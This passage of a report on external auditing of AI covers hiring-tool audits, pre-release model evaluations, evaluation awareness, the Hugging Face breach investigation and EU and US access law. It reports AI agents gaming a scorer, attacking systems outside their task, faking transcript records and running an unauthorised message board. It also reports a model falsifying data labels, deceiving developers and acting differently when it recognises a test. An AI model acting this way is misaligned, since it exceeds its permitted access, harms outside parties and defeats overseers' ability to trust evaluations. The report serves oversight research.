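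Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give applicants. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, or it may have decided that the law does not apply to its tool. The rules cover only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and an outsider can't check the employer's decision. The published ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general, because an employer with bad results has more reason than others to decide that its tool is exempt.

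Enforcement has been weak. The New York State Comptroller found in a December 2025 review that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

### Tests before release

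Outside evaluators can usually query a language model before its release, and can sometimes read its written reasoning, but they often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Apollo had three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read its reasoning on two of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate for this task and these instructions is about 0.015 per cent.

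Apollo nevertheless declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment because the testing period was short and Astra was aware of being tested. References to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7 per cent at the lower of those settings. Apollo could not make the more useful comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol because it had never had access to that model's reasoning.

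Apollo had reached a similar view of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. According to the model's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo received one early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. It found no extreme misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Apollo deserves credit for these refusals, because tens of thousands of clean runs give a very small margin of error, which a reader could easily mistake for strong evidence about the model's behaviour in use.

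Evaluation awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects outside the exercise and invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. It did such things in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. No real project was affected, because other language models simulated all the tools.

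Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much weaker evidence about what it would do on the real internet. But the Institute points out that models from other companies have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions. The Institute was still testing how much this belief affected Astra's behaviour. The test does establish that Astra can plan and carry out such an attack, and that clearer instructions make it much less likely to do so.

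#### Making the test look like use

One remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks its own employees had given to models, replayed each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete it with simulated tools. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

To check the realism of the simulation, OpenAI showed another model, acting as a distinguisher in the theory's sense, pairs of original and simulated runs and asked which was real. It chose the simulated run 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart. That is fairly close, but a better distinguisher might tell them apart more often, and the model under test may notice clues that this one misses. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated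 tasks, compared with 0.76 per cent for the original conversations, which came from a mixture of models.

OpenAI also repeated the comparison using only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the whole improvement, though the models may have recognised a test without mentioning it.

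An outside evaluator would need a large collection of real conversations to use this method, and ordinary query access doesn't provide one. Usage records may be more useful than model weights for this purpose.

### Evaluations that used internals or internal documents

Access to a model's internals can reveal that it recognises a test, even when it leaves this out of its reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that interpretability tools showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without mentioning this in its reasoning.

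Anthropic has since made such checks part of its own audits. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an automated investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript. A second model then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal evidence connects the tested model's awareness of the test to its behavior. A score of 6 or more means the awareness shaped a concrete choice.

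| Model | Measure | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Reasoning mentions the test, Apollo's tasks | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 41.1–50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning shows awareness, simulated coding tasks | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same | 9.6% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internals link awareness to a choice, Anthropic's audit | 32% | cheema |
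| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% | cheema |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% | cheema |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% | cheema |

The measures differ too much to compare the two companies' models, but within each measure the newer models mostly score higher. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of what difference the awareness made. In the 43 per cent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 may have behaved better than it would have in real use, or worse, or differently in some harmless way, so a reader can't tell how far to adjust the audit's other results.

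Researchers can change a model's internals to investigate whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. A speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed features associated with fake or suspicious content. The models then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this if awareness had been holding the misbehaviour back, but the speaker notes that the causal question is not settled. A feature for suspicious content might also affect how carefully a model acts for reasons unrelated to tests.

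Outside bodies have more often received a company's internal findings than access to the model's internals. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its developer's work. Two of the claims that METR (2026) examined were that Anthropic's assessment had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from an assessment of that kind. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was again evaluation awareness. A review like this can determine whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion. But if the model recognised that it was being tested, the review has the same weakness as the company's assessment, however many documents the company shares.

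Anthropic later rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations.

### The Hugging Face breach

The largest of those incidents happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires breaking into a target program, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings and an unusually full account of their access.

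The investigators and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up. The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and used about \$400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material.

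The investigators couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. So although the investigators worked inside the company and saw material that few outsiders see, they had only records of the main model.

The records were enough to reconstruct much of what happened. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and their reasoning shows they knew this was outside their task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record, so it showed one command while the computer ran another.

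#### Checking the records

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show what share of agents joined in. After the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

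To test how complete the new set of transcripts was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Other auditors could check one record against another in the same way, though here both records came from OpenAI. METR also could not rule out that agents had altered the message board, because OpenAI copied it only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it.

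The investigators could not read all this material in six days. Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. Relying on the company's own model to read the evidence makes an auditor less independent than the contract suggests.

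#### What remained open

The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. It also ended on 13 July, although agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems later. Further records might be enough to answer all these questions.

Another excluded question was whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. The transcripts from July show only what the agents did in the circumstances they met. Answering the question would require running the model, so the lack of query access would have been a serious obstacle even with unlimited time.

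OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing.

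#### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model in the breach as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so no test of a finished product would have covered it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders should work inside AI companies throughout development, with the same access as employees.

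Leading companies promised something like this in September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo is one of the four assessors. Under the terms in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo evaluators will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits. They are allowed to explain those limits publicly, which will let readers judge how much a clean result shows.

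### Access that the law grants

All the examinations of language models described above depended on the developer's consent. European law gives public authorities some rights to demand access, under conditions that vary with the type of system.

Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and the training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. This access applies where relevant and is limited to what the authorities need for their tasks. They can get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if it is necessary for assessing whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

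Some high-risk systems also need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Annex VII lets this body examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only after it has tried all other reasonable means and found them insufficient. This is clearer than the access described in Article 74, which refers to "source code", a term that may not include the weights.

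The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. It may check compliance this way only if the information it has already requested is insufficient, but the article sets no such condition for investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The 2026 implementing regulation adds weights and hosting infrastructure to the list. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

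The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so these powers may not cover an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face breach.

#### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks. The main exceptions are when the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, and when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

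As Charnock and colleagues explain, the code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time without specifying what that means in each case, though it gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. After release, signatories should also give some independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. This is more than ordinary customers get, but it doesn't guarantee access to weights or activations.

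#### The United States

American law gives outside auditors much less access. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used third-party evaluators, but it doesn't give evaluators a right of access. The law also requires developers to report incidents, but only narrowly defined ones. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger this duty, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

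The three main federal proposals would have the government evaluate advanced models and let it block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Congress had not passed any of the three by early December 2026.

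### Must auditors try cheaper access first?

Several of these laws put less demanding forms of access first. Under New York's rules, past records take priority over test data, which an auditor can produce only by running the tool. Article 74 puts data, documents and tests before source code, and Annex VII puts all other reasonable means before access to the trained model. Under Article 92, the AI Office must find the available information insufficient before it evaluates a provider's compliance, but not before it investigates a systemic risk.

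The theory partly supports starting with the lowest level of access. Each formal level includes the ones below it, so a discrepancy that an auditor finds in the records is still a discrepancy whatever the code contains. If the auditor finds from the records that a credit-scoring tool overstates one group's risk by 20 percentage points, the authority has little need for the weights. New York's order also suits its own audit, because an impact ratio describes what happened to actual applicants, which an auditor can measure directly from past records.

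Requiring an auditor to first exhaust the methods that need less access is harder to defend. An auditor can never run every possible test on a set of records, and a model of modest size can pass all the tests up to a given size while being wrong about many individuals. The auditor can also know in advance that past records won't contain the matched pairs of applications a test needs, or that queries won't find a backdoor with a long secret password. Making the auditor try anyway takes time and shows the company which questions to expect.

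Of the two European provisions, Article 74 requires other methods to be exhausted *or* proved insufficient, so an authority could argue before running any tests that a theorem or a simple calculation proves them insufficient. Annex VII requires both, which makes that argument harder for a notified body to use.

The laws also treat documents as a less demanding step before code, but an authority may still need the training records after it has the complete model, for instance to check a copyright claim. Weights may also be less useful than queries if the authority lacks the computers to run them, so code is not always the last and best step.
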